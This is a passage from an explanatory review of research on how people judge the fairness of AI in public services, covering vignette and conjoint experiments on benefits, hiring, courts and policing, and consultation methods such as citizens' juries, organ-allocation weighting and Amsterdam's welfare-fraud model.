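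Everyone read about Alex, who has a long-term health condition and is nervous about the assessment. A social worker visits Alex at home and asks questions for about an hour. When Alex becomes tearful, the social worker allows time to recover. The story then continues in one of three ways. In the first, the social worker has typed notes throughout and reviews them afterwards. In the second, software has recorded the conversation and produced an AI summary, which the social worker checks and corrects. In the third, the social worker uses the AI summary without checking it. The carers then rated nine aspects of the process from 1 to 5.

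| The process... | Typed notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| let Alex express themselves | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| aimed to understand Alex's situation fully | 3.87 | 3.69 | 2.95 |
| gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| was impartial | 3.94 | 3.79 | 3.21 |
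| respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| collected only the information it needed | 3.54 | 3.28 | 3.33 |

On the first six points, checked AI notes scored about as well as typed ones. They scored slightly lower on four of the six, so small differences may exist, but none was statistically significant. Unchecked notes scored significantly worse than both on every point except the last. The largest drop was in whether the process treated Alex as a person, even though the social worker behaved identically during the visit in all three versions.

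Checking the AI notes did not remove the concern about privacy. Among carers who read about typed notes, those who thought the process respected Alex's privacy outnumbered those who disagreed by 52.5 percentage points. With checked AI notes, the margin was 15.3 points. But both AI versions involved an audio recording and the typed version did not, so the experiment can't separate unease about AI from unease about recording someone crying in their own home. A fourth group that read about a social worker writing notes from a recording without AI would have helped.

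The wording may also have exaggerated the benefit of checking. Carers in the third group read that the social worker had used the summary "without manually checking its accuracy against the recording". Few councils would describe their practice so bluntly, and the sentence draws attention to a failing that a real client would probably never hear about. The second group was told that the social worker had checked the summary and made any necessary corrections, but staff with a large caseload may only glance at it. Checks can also lapse after a pilot, as they largely did with the Home Office's asylum summaries. A council can reasonably cite the carers' ratings in support of a tool only if its staff do the checking.

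The carers also wrote more than 45,000 words of comments, from which Meers and colleagues identified four attitudes. Enthusiasts thought the software would let the social worker concentrate on the person instead of a laptop. Pragmatists had doubts but considered the technology inevitable, given how stretched social care is. Resistant carers thought the software could not pick up tone, emotion or body language. Cautious adopters would accept the tool if a person made the decision and Alex consented, and many also wanted Alex to see the summary and be able to correct it.

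None of the nine ratings would have revealed that last condition. The researchers tested review by the social worker, but many carers wanted review by the client as well. Client review might also be a better check, since clients know what they said.

The three endings also don't mention saving time, so a carer who would have accepted some loss of privacy for an assessment two weeks earlier had no way to say so. Experiments that force a trade-off can test for such preferences. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes one with benefit recipients.

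### Courts in Kenya, the United States and Germany

Not all studies from other countries find a loss of legitimacy. Brian Flanagan and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,246 Kenyans about a judge who had received a legal analysis from a clerk. Some read that the clerk was human and others that it was an AI system. According to Sargeant, the two groups' ratings of the decision's legitimacy did not differ significantly, and those who read about the AI clerk rated it above the middle of the scale.

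Kenyans may trust their human officials less than the British do, or be more hopeful about AI. But the studies also made different comparisons. In the Kenyan experiment, reported in *The Rule of Law or Robots*, the judge gets help in both versions and only the helper changes. The British experiments added AI to a process that people may have imagined as a judge carefully reading every page. The tasks differed too, since the Kenyan helper advised on the law and the British tools condensed one person's evidence. People might accept AI research on what a statute means and still want a human to read their medical records. We can't tell how much of the difference is due to nationality until somebody runs the same scenario in both countries.

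In the United States, Anna Fine and colleagues asked 1,800 people about judges who used no AI, used it as a supplement or relied on it entirely. Respondents preferred judges who used no AI, and ratings of legitimacy and procedural fairness fell most when the judge relied on AI entirely.

Black participants rated judges higher on legitimacy and procedural fairness than white and Hispanic participants did. People who trusted AI also tended to think that judges trusted it, and this link was stronger among Black participants. Fine and colleagues suggest that some groups may see AI as a possible corrective to human bias. The idea is plausible, but these results only weakly support it. The higher ratings were for judges in general, not just those who used AI, and the link doesn't show why participants trusted AI or thought judges did.

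In a German experiment that tests the idea more directly, Jonas Ludwig and colleagues surveyed 298 members of the public and 267 judges at regional courts in Bavaria about AI in criminal sentencing. When members of the public learned how unequal sentences were, they became more willing to accept AI. The judges did not, perhaps because they already knew about the inequality, and they were much more sceptical throughout. So the public's view of an AI tool depends partly on how well they think people do the job now. A description that dwells on the present system's faults therefore favours AI more than one that leaves them out.

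### Whether people want a human or a careful decision

These studies also bear on the older question of why people want to be heard. In experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered fully automated judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed when the person in the case got a hearing before the AI judge, and when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they thought human judges were more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether people had a chance to speak, or whether the judge understood their point of view, mattered less.

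If that is right, much of the objection to AI is about results and could weaken as evidence of accuracy accumulates. A deployer would do better to publish error rates than to give its software a friendlier tone. The comments in the British tribunal experiments suggest otherwise, since people wrote about voice and dignity. But the two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because someone who calls a summary a shortcut could mean that the judge will miss something, that the appellant deserved the judge's full attention, or quite possibly both.

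Ratings alone may not show what people value. Aljuneidi and colleagues found no effect of the differences they tested on participants' ratings, but in interviews people stressed the importance of human contact and of being able to appeal. A deployer that collected only ratings could have concluded that its choices made no difference to people. Interviews can also mislead, because people may stress appeals when an interviewer invites them to talk about fairness but rarely think of them otherwise.

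### The effect of the label

These experiments partly measure how people react to the word "AI". In a Czech study by Jakub Harašta and colleagues, 75 lawyers and law students scored two legal documents, both written by people but one labelled as AI-generated. Documents labelled as human-written averaged 4.69 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.21 for those labelled as AI-generated.

In experiments by Eike Schneiders and colleagues with 288 people in total, British participants were more willing to act on legal advice from AI than from a lawyer when they didn't know the source. When they did know, there was no significant difference. The preference for the AI's advice doesn't mean it was better. The researchers noted that it was more complex and often sounded more confident, which may have been enough to impress people who couldn't check it.

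A person can reasonably care who read the evidence in a decision about their benefits, even if the text comes out the same, because that is part of how the decision was made. This makes it less convincing to criticize the drop in the tribunal ratings as just prejudice against a label. That criticism would be fair for a legal document, since a contract is equally correct whoever drafted it.

Views of AI can also change with use. In a small American study by Hagan, 15 people tried an AI tool for legal help, and their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, although the tool had invented court cases and referred people to the wrong jurisdiction. The low ratings in scenario experiments might therefore improve once people have dealt with AI in practice, but the improvement would not prove that a deployer's tool was reliable.

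### Hypothetical cases and real results

A person who reads about Alex doesn't wait for Alex's care or live with the decision. Scenario experiments therefore probably understate the value of speed, because the burden of a delay is hard to feel on someone else's behalf, and they may also understate the harm of a wrong refusal. Real contact with officials seems to shift opinion a little. In the OECD survey, people who had recently used an administrative service were five percentage points more likely than others to expect fair treatment. Some of that gap may exist because people who distrust the state avoid its offices when they can.

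People who win their case tend to think better of the process than people who lose, even when officials treated them identically. The carers never learned what support Alex received, so their ratings reflect the process alone. This helps isolate the effect of the notes, but real claimants always learn the result.

Suppose 80% of people whose claims succeed call the process fair, as do 40% of those whose claims fail. An office that approves half its claims would get a fairness rating of 60%. If it began approving 70%, the rating would rise to 68%, even though the office had not listened more carefully or explained its decisions better. People could easily credit the rise to an AI tool introduced that year. They can also blame a good tool for a lower rating if it arrives just as the rules become stricter. This is one reason to measure perceived fairness separately among people whose claims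 fail.

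## What people give up when they must choose

When researchers make people choose between systems that each have something the other lacks, their choices can differ considerably from ratings. In several of these experiments, the public gave up openness or human involvement for better results, which is hard to reconcile with the poor ratings people gave AI in the tribunal experiments.

### How a conjoint experiment works

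People are often poor judges of how much each feature of a product matters to them. Marketing researchers developed conjoint experiments to infer this from their choices instead. Participants repeatedly choose between two options, and a computer varies the features at random.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed pairs of hiring systems to 1,919 American job seekers and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. One pair looked like this.

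| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | A human, after suggestions from AI |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 10% | 30% |
| Explanation | None | Meaningful explanation |
| Human evaluation from the start | Available | Available |
| Human review after a rejection | Available | Available |
| Independent bias audit | Not available | Not available |

Someone who picks System B accepts three times as many wrongful rejections in return for a human decision and an explanation. A single choice can't show which of the two persuaded them, but each job seeker made eight choices. Because the computer set each feature independently, systems with and without a human review were, on average, the same in every other respect. If people chose systems with a review more often, the review must be the reason.

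The average marginal component effect is the change in the probability that people choose a system when one feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features and all participants. For the human review it was 15.6 percentage points. Since people choose exactly half of the systems they see, they must have picked about 58% of those with a review and 42% of those without. In about half the pairs, the two systems didn't differ on this feature, so the effect was larger in the pairs where they did. When only one system offered a review, people would have picked it about 66% of the time.

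| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 points |
| A human decides with help from AI, instead of AI alone | +27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

These effects depend on the range of options. At the same rate, cutting wrongful rejections from 12% to 10% would have been worth only about 3 points, and accuracy would have looked less important than the audit. An employer choosing between two products with similar error rates might therefore do more for applicants by adding a review than by buying the slightly more accurate product.

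The average effect of a feature can also be positive when most people dislike it. If 60 out of 100 people are 5 percentage points less likely to choose a system with the feature, and the other 40 are 30 points more likely to, the average effect is +9 points.

### Speed against wrongful refusals

In three studies with 3,249 participants altogether, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people to weigh faster benefit decisions against more false rejections. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* reports all three, including the study of benefit recipients that the Max Planck Society summarised.

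| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Wait with human officials | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time the AI saved | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks | 0 to 50% |
| Extra false rejections by the AI | 5 to 30% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 50% |
| Task | Rate AI against an official, from 0 to 100 | The same | Choose between two AI systems |
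| Extra false rejections that offset a faster decision | 2.4 points per week | 5 points per week | 0.2% per 1% of the wait |

Only the last of these was a conjoint experiment. In the other two, scores ran from 0 (the person definitely wanted a public servant to decide) to 100 (they definitely wanted the AI). The exchange rate of 2.4 points means that an AI system's average score stayed about the same if it became a week faster but its false rejections rose by 2.4 percentage points.

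That trade is between two AI systems, and it doesn't mean people would accept an AI in place of an official on the same terms. British participants gave an average score of 45.4 to an AI that was as fast and accurate as an official, so they slightly preferred the official. Making the AI a week faster and 5 points less accurate would leave that preference about the same.

The British figure is twice the American one, but a week was a quarter of the four-week British wait and only an eighth of the eight-week American wait. As a share of the wait, both rates come to about 0.2 for each 1% of time saved, the same as in the third study, so the difference probably doesn't mean that the British are more tolerant of errors. People may have judged the time saved against the normal wait, although the studies weren't designed to test this.

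An agency would also need to know how participants understood the percentages. In the 2024 study, participants read that a 10% higher chance of false rejection meant a rise from 30% to 33%. In the earlier studies, they read that the AI made "5% more false rejections" than public servants, which could mean 5 percentage points or one-twentieth more. If officials wrongly refuse 300 of every 1,000 entitled people, a rise of 2.4 percentage points adds 24 refusals, while a rise of 2.4% adds about seven.

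### How claimants differed

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points out of 100 in the 2022 US study and 5.7 in the UK. They were less willing at every combination of speed and accuracy. The gap is modest compared with the differences within each group. Judging by the spread of the UK scores, a randomly chosen claimant would favour AI more than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 44% of the time.

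The conjoint experiment doesn't support the conclusion that claimants care more about accuracy. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance that people would choose a system.

| Size of the change | More false rejections: claimants | More false rejections: non-claimants | Shorter wait: claimants | Shorter wait: non-claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −12 | −11 | +1 | +6 |
| 20% | −25 | −26 | +5 | +9 |
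| 30% | −35 | −39 | +7 | +12 |
| 40% | −48 | −53 | +7 | +16 |
| 50% | −58 | −64 | +11 | +19 |

Overall, claimants gave speed about half the weight that non-claimants did, and gave accuracy about 9% less weight. Claimants therefore valued accuracy more relative to speed than non-claimants did, but not more in absolute terms. Careless answers could have lowered both weights, but should have lowered them by similar proportions. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants don't recognise. The experiment couldn't identify these priorities because it varied only speed and accuracy.

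These studies also counted people as claimants only if they said they were claiming at the time. The British study, for example, asked whether they received Universal Credit. Someone with no income who is waiting for a first payment might value speed much more. Someone an agency has wrongly refused might give more weight to accuracy, but wouldn't count as a recipient.

About half of the participants answered from the other group's point of view. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 points in the UK, even though those in the UK earned 3 pence for every guess within 5 points of the claimants' average. These bonuses could add at most 60 pence to a £1.60 fee, so a larger reward might have produced better guesses. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon did not guess noticeably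 better.

Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse. The British results support this, since claimants' guesses were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. The American results are more mixed. In 2022, claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points. In the conjoint experiment, they judged fairly well how much speed mattered to non-claimants but underestimated how much accuracy mattered by 8 points. Non-claimants made a smaller error about accuracy, overestimating its importance to claimants by 4.9 points. More consistently, non-claimants misjudged claimants in all three studies. Officials who have never claimed benefits would therefore do better to ask claimants than to guess their answers. A survey of the general public is a poor substitute because most respondents will be non-claimants.

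In the UK, participants also said whether each AI system would raise or lower their trust in the government if it replaced public servants. Loss of trust was more strongly correlated with extra false rejections (about 0.4) than gains in trust were with time saved (0.21 for claimants and 0.25 for non-claimants). Participants were predicting their own trust, and they may react differently to a real scandal or improvement.

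Some British participants read that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed it, but this had no significant effect on their preferences. Job seekers, by contrast, put considerable value on a human review. The British study's design may explain the difference, because each participant read about the appeal in every scenario or in none, so nobody compared systems with and without an appeal. Participants may also have assumed that claimants could appeal against an official's decision, in which case the appeal gave them no reason to prefer the AI.

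### Choosing results over process

Two German experiments suggest that the public cares much more about how well an algorithm works than about how open it is. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 3,000 people about software that predicts burglaries or skin cancer. In each of ten rounds, participants chose one of two algorithms or neither. The algorithms differed in the share of burglaries or cancers they predicted, their yearly cost per household, who could see how they worked, and whether stakeholders had given an opinion or their consent.

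Participants gave up transparency for an increase of about 4 to 6 percentage points in the share of cases predicted. They gave up stakeholder involvement for even less. They valued thorough testing by independent experts no more than letting the police see how the software worked, although experts are more likely to notice a hidden bias.

Whether these gains in effectiveness are small, as König and colleagues describe them, depends on the starting point. In the version of the experiment with realistic figures for burglary, the software predicted 5%, 10% or 15% of cases. Adding 4.5 percentage points to 5% nearly doubles the number of burglaries the police could anticipate. In the version with realistic figures for skin cancer, the rates were 85%, 90% and 95%, and a rise from 85% to 91% would cut missed cancers from 15 in every 100 to nine. A person who gives up transparency for gains like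 these may still care a good deal about transparency.

Participants also had little sense of what good performance would be. Those who saw algorithms that caught 5% to 15% of cases were no more inclined to reject them than those who saw algorithms that caught 85% to 95%. Telling people that human experts predict only 2.1% of burglaries made no difference either. Participants seem to have compared the options only with each other, so an agency could make mediocre software look attractive by presenting it beside something worse.

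*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports British experiments that support the same conclusion. In December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT's release, 2,143 people chose between systems for deciding on work visas and residents' parking permits. Some of the parking decisions followed simple rules about location, and others gave officials wide discretion to consider need and caring responsibilities. The effects in the table are again in percentage points.

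| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Details of the algorithm not available | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

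In this experiment, cost and accuracy had the largest effects on people's choices. Human involvement mattered little, but losing the right to appeal deterred people at least as much as cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% attracted them.

The wording may also have made human involvement look less important. Even when the human share was zero, participants read that an administrator processed the application with the algorithm making 100% of the decision, so a person was still involved. By contrast, Wang and colleagues offered job seekers a system in which "AI decides alone", and found that adding a human was worth about 27 points instead of 4 or less.

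### When nothing has to be given up

*What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (Haim and Yogev, 2025) reports a conjoint study in which 1,213 American adults each evaluated five proposals for algorithms in government programmes. The proposals varied in nine features, and participants rated how acceptable, fair and efficient each one was. Explanations, notice, the option of a hearing and human involvement all made proposals more acceptable. Participants could approve of one proposal without rejecting another, so someone who liked hearings didn't have to accept more errors to get them.

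*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, with 2,475 people in the US and UK, that directly tested how having to choose affects what people favour. Some participants rated how important it was that an AI system's decisions could be explained, and they put it above "moderately important", even for a system that was right 90% of the time. Other participants had to set a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate, and they leaned towards accuracy.

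The average setting was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, a small lean given that an AI that is never right is useless however well it explains itself. Some participants may have found the extremes hard to imagine, or used the middle of the slider to say that they wanted both. A choice between 90% and 95% accuracy would have been closer to what an agency faces.

Ratings and choices therefore don't necessarily contradict each other, because a person can think explanations are very important and still give them up for fewer mistakes. A deployer with only the ratings doesn't know how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. But if it relies on the choices alone, it may drop explanations even when it could have provided them without losing accuracy.

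Choice experiments also give people information they don't usually have, such as the AI's error rate. The tribunal experiments didn't give it, so participants had to guess, and a human who reads the file may have seemed the best available protection against mistakes. Stating the error rate removes part of that reason for wanting a human, but not all of it, since the job seekers saw the error rates and still wanted a human to decide.

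People also judge the figures in light of their own beliefs. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 Americans choose between decision makers for bail or bank loans. The experiment gave humans and algorithms equally good performance figures on average. In the bail version, people who believed that humans were fairer and better at keeping crime low in real life chose the human 63% of the time. Those who believed this of algorithms chose the algorithm 56% of the time.

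### Equal treatment of groups

Bansak and Paulson also tested outcome fairness. In the bail version, participants saw how many crimes were committed by people each decision maker mistakenly released, and what share of white defendants and of minority defendants it wrongly held in jail. Participants gave little weight to the gap between the two groups. They valued closing a gap of 20 percentage points only as much as cutting both groups' wrongful detention rates by three points.

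When asked directly about their priorities, 26% of participants put fairness first and 20% chose a low rate of wrongful detention. People may say they value fairness because they feel they should, or they may support it in principle without being willing to give up much for it. The display probably played some part too, because participants saw the two rates but had to work out the gap themselves. However, people who spent longer on the survey or had a degree gave the gap no more weight.

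The low weight participants gave to the gap between groups also understates how much they acted on fairness. They cared more about wrongful detention of minority defendants than of white ones. Someone worried about racial bias could choose the decision maker that wrongly jailed the fewest minority defendants, without comparing the groups.

Fairness won more support when researchers spelled out the disadvantage. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 Americans to choose between two algorithms for loans, insurance or healthcare. One was more accurate but misclassified a group such as women more often, and participants read exactly how much more. The other reduced that gap but was 5, 10 or 20 percentage points less accurate. Participants chose the more equal algorithm in 53.5%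 of cases. Their support fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew, and rose when the disadvantaged group had more to lose. Democrats favoured equal impact and Republicans favoured accuracy, a disagreement that the nearly even total does not show.

### Stakes and personal involvement

The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes make people insist on a careful process. Nussberger and colleagues found that when more was at risk, people rated explanations as more important but were also readier to sacrifice them for accuracy. The effect on the trade-off was tiny when each participant saw only one level of risk. König and colleagues found similar trade-offs for burglary and skin cancer. The subject of a decision may matter more than its seriousness. Haim and Yogev found that the policy area had the largest effect on fairness and acceptability, and British citizens' juries described in *Trading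 off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* favoured accuracy in healthcare but elsewhere valued explanations at least as much as accuracy.

Another possibility is that people care more about process when they are the ones being judged. The job seekers, who gave human involvement and appeals a lot of weight, were choosing a system for their own applications, while most participants in the German and visa experiments were thinking about a service for society in general. But Horvath and colleagues found that human involvement mattered no more for parking permits, which participants might need themselves, than for visas, which they wouldn't. Parking is a minor matter for most people, so this is weak evidence against the idea. A proper test would offer benefit claimants and the general public the same choices between accuracy, appeals and human decisions. Dong and colleagues compared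 the two groups but didn't offer those choices.

People may also use a system they object to. On a five-point scale, the job seekers' intention to apply to employers that use AI averaged 3.24, while their belief that AI hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85. An employer that treats a steady flow of applications as approval would misread at least some applicants. A benefits agency has even less reason to treat applications as approval, because claimants usually can't go elsewhere.

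### Whether accuracy is part of fairness

The clash between the two kinds of study would be smaller if people already counted accuracy as part of fairness, and there is some evidence that they do. In the visa experiment, raising accuracy from 80% to 99% improved fairness ratings more than any other change, and in the parking experiments it mattered about as much as an appeal. More human involvement made little or no difference to these ratings. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, reports that people judge whether an algorithm may fairly use a piece of information largely by whether it is relevant, reliable and a cause of the outcome.

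People may even judge the process by a result that nobody could have known in advance. *Artificial fairness?* describes an experiment on police decisions in which participants trusted a decision more when it turned out well. Average fairness ratings were also higher after a success in all four comparisons, whether a human or an algorithm had made the decision. But people do distinguish accuracy from fairness. Haim and Yogev found that accuracy had its largest effect on how efficient people thought an algorithm was.

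Wang and colleagues tested whether people want procedural safeguards only because they correct mistakes. A human review that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would save five qualified applicants in every 100 when the system wrongly rejected 10%, and 15 when it wrongly rejected 30%. If that were the only reason job seekers wanted the review, the value they put on avoiding errors implies it should have been worth about 7 points in the more accurate system and 21 in the less accurate one. But its value hardly changed, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than about 3 points with reasonable confidence.

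The job seekers valued the review as much in the more accurate system, which is hard to explain if they wanted it only to correct errors. They may have trusted the review less when the system made more mistakes, or they may not have thought about how many errors it would catch. They also preferred a human who decided on every application to one who saw only those the AI had passed. This preference didn't grow with the error rate either, even though only the first arrangement lets a human accept someone the AI would reject. An agency that cuts its false rejections from 30% to 10% therefore shouldn't assume that people will mind losing the right to a review any less.

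## How public bodies can find out what affected people value

In a choice experiment, the researchers decide which options to offer. Participants can't add an option, ask an expert what the figures mean or object to the whole idea. Public bodies have used other methods, some of which let participants do these things.

| Method | Who answers | What they do | What officials get | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
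|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise priority exercise | Volunteers | Compare goals two at a time | A percentage weight for each goal | Staff time for outreach and modelling | Exact-looking weights from a narrow group |
| Citizens' jury | A small cross-section of the public | Hear evidence for several days, then vote | Votes and reasons | Jurors' pay, witnesses and facilitators | Few people, whom the choice of witnesses may sway |
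| Standing council | Citizens and interest groups | Advise on plans as they come up | Written advice, which may be to stop | Continuing support from staff | Officials can set the advice aside |
| Asking intermediaries | Advisers and lawyers | Describe their clients' experiences | Accounts of recurring problems | Interviews and meetings | People without an adviser go unheard |

### Comparing goals two at a time

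When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them, under rules set by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). The old rules put distance first, so a patient 249 nautical miles from the donor could come ahead of a much sicker one 251 miles away. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for the network's board, describes an analysis in which distance accounted for 81% of the ranking under those rules and medical priority for only 10%.

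The network wanted to replace these rules with a single score for each patient, and had to decide how much each goal should count. It gathered views with the analytic hierarchy process, which turns comparisons between pairs of goals into percentage weights.

Suppose a participant considers three goals: treating the most urgent patients, choosing patients who will live longest after the transplant, and placing organs efficiently, which mostly means placing them nearby. The participant thinks urgency is twice as important as survival and four times as important as efficiency. They also think survival is three times as important as efficiency.

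| | Compared with urgency | Compared with survival | Compared with efficiency | Product | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.00 | 55.8% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.14 | 32.0% |
| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.44 | 12.2% |

Each weight is the cube root for that row divided by 3.58, the sum of all three cube roots. The answers aren't perfectly consistent, because two times three is six and the participant said four. The weights are a compromise between the answers, and analysts can follow up with people whose answers badly contradict one another.

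The weights determine how patients rank. Suppose patient A scores 80 out of 100 for urgency, 50 for survival and 20 for efficiency, and patient B scores 50, 60 and 100. A ranks first, with 63.1 points to B's 59.3. If the network raised the weight on efficiency by five percentage points and cut the other two in proportion, B would rank first, with 61.6 points to A's 60.6.

The real exercise covered six goals, which makes 15 pairs, and was open online until October 2020. According to OPTN (2020) minutes, 44% of the nearly 200 participants worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a category that included relatives and donors. Only 17% of the 57 people in this category, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to respond.

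Staff of the organisations that recover and place organs prioritised efficiency more than other groups did, perhaps because they have to send blood samples across the country for matching. Most other groups ranked it near the bottom. Participants as a whole gave efficiency 10% of the weight, and the network's lung committee gave it 9% in the same exercise.

The answers seem to have influenced the committee. Its members had given urgency three times the weight of survival after a transplant, while several groups of participants weighted the two about equally. The final score also weights them equally, at 25% each. The rest of the score goes to children (20%), patients whose biology makes them hard to match (15%), efficiency (10%) and past living donors (5%). Some participants had said that one year was too short a period for measuring survival, and the committee extended it to five years.

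Nobody who took part in 2020 could have known how equal weights would affect the number of deaths on the waiting list. In simulations the following year, with efficiency at 10%, equal weights led to 260 such deaths, compared with 231 when urgency counted double. Both figures were far below the 435 under the old rules. The share of patients who died within two years of a transplant was almost the same either way (23.4% and 23.7%), but the committee was trying to improve five-year survival, which this figure doesn't measure.

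Asking people whether survival matters more than urgency also doesn't show how much of one they would give up for the other. According to OPTN minutes, network staff tried to deal with this by working out what they called exchange rates. Under the weights the network adopted, for example, a patient who joined the list before turning 18 gets 20 points, as many as an adult gets for being 80% of the way up the urgency scale. Someone who says children should have priority may not want them to have that much.

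The questionnaire is easy to reuse. The network ran a similar exercise for kidneys in early 2022, with 431 participants (OPTN, 2022). Most of the effort goes into outreach and simulations, which took about two years for lungs.

### Citizens' juries

Members of a citizens' jury hear evidence and question experts before they give their views. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two juries of 18 people, one held in Manchester and one in Coventry in February 2019. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and prior views on automated decisions.

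Each jury lasted five days. Some witnesses argued for a position and others gave a neutral account, and three independent overseers checked the materials for bias. On the third and fourth days the jurors worked through four scenarios. They met in small groups to list the advantages and disadvantages of three systems, then voted anonymously and gave their reasons.

| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
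|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In stroke diagnosis, jurors thought greater accuracy would save lives and that patients don't usually ask how doctors reached a diagnosis. In recruitment, accuracy meant less to them because they doubted that there was one best person for a job, and they thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. In criminal justice, they wanted people to be able to challenge a decision and learn from it, and many doubted that software could make such judgements at all.

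One juror said of the kidney system, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That is a good argument from the recipient's point of view, but patients whom the system passes over have more reason to want an explanation. Some jurors worried that the system might favour people who were already healthier.

The choice of witnesses may also explain some of the difference. In the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment despite seeing the same materials. Manchester's votes split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one. With groups this small, a few persuasive members could have caused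 that disagreement.

Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses. These payments came to £18,900 across all jurors, before the cost of facilitators, witnesses, recruitment and venues. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, helped pay for the juries because it was preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that invented citizens' juries and helped run these two, describes plans to discuss the results with developers and other businesses in workshops. An interim report by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute (2019) drew on the juries and industry, and under the eventual guidance, organisations should consider the context of a decision.

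The juries didn't consider benefit claims, so a benefits office can't tell from their votes which system its claimants would choose. The jurors' reasons are more useful, because a person whose claim fails can use an explanation to appeal or to reapply with better evidence, much as the jurors thought a rejected job applicant could.

### A council that said no

Jurors and survey participants answer the questions they are given, while a standing council can also raise its own concerns. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which had up to 15 members drawn from citizens and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare policy whether or not the city had asked.

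In 2021 Amsterdam was developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city's public register lists the model as using 15 data points and trained on past applications. An employee still carried out the investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) describes the project as an attempt to show that a city could use AI against welfare fraud ethically and effectively. Biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people in the Dutch welfare system, and Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating that harm.

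According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the project team gave the council a detailed presentation at the end of 2021, covering the data, the variables and the team's own analysis of bias. The council took time to deliberate and in March 2022 advised the city to stop. It had three objections:

- The model treated characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk, which the council considered discriminatory.
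- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough openness or democratic control.

The team removed variables that might lead to discrimination, took more care to show it was using personal data responsibly, and went ahead with a pilot from April to August 2023. The city reported that the model seemed to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer applications, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. Both accounts could be right if women did worse in the pilot but the city couldn't establish whether the model was the cause.

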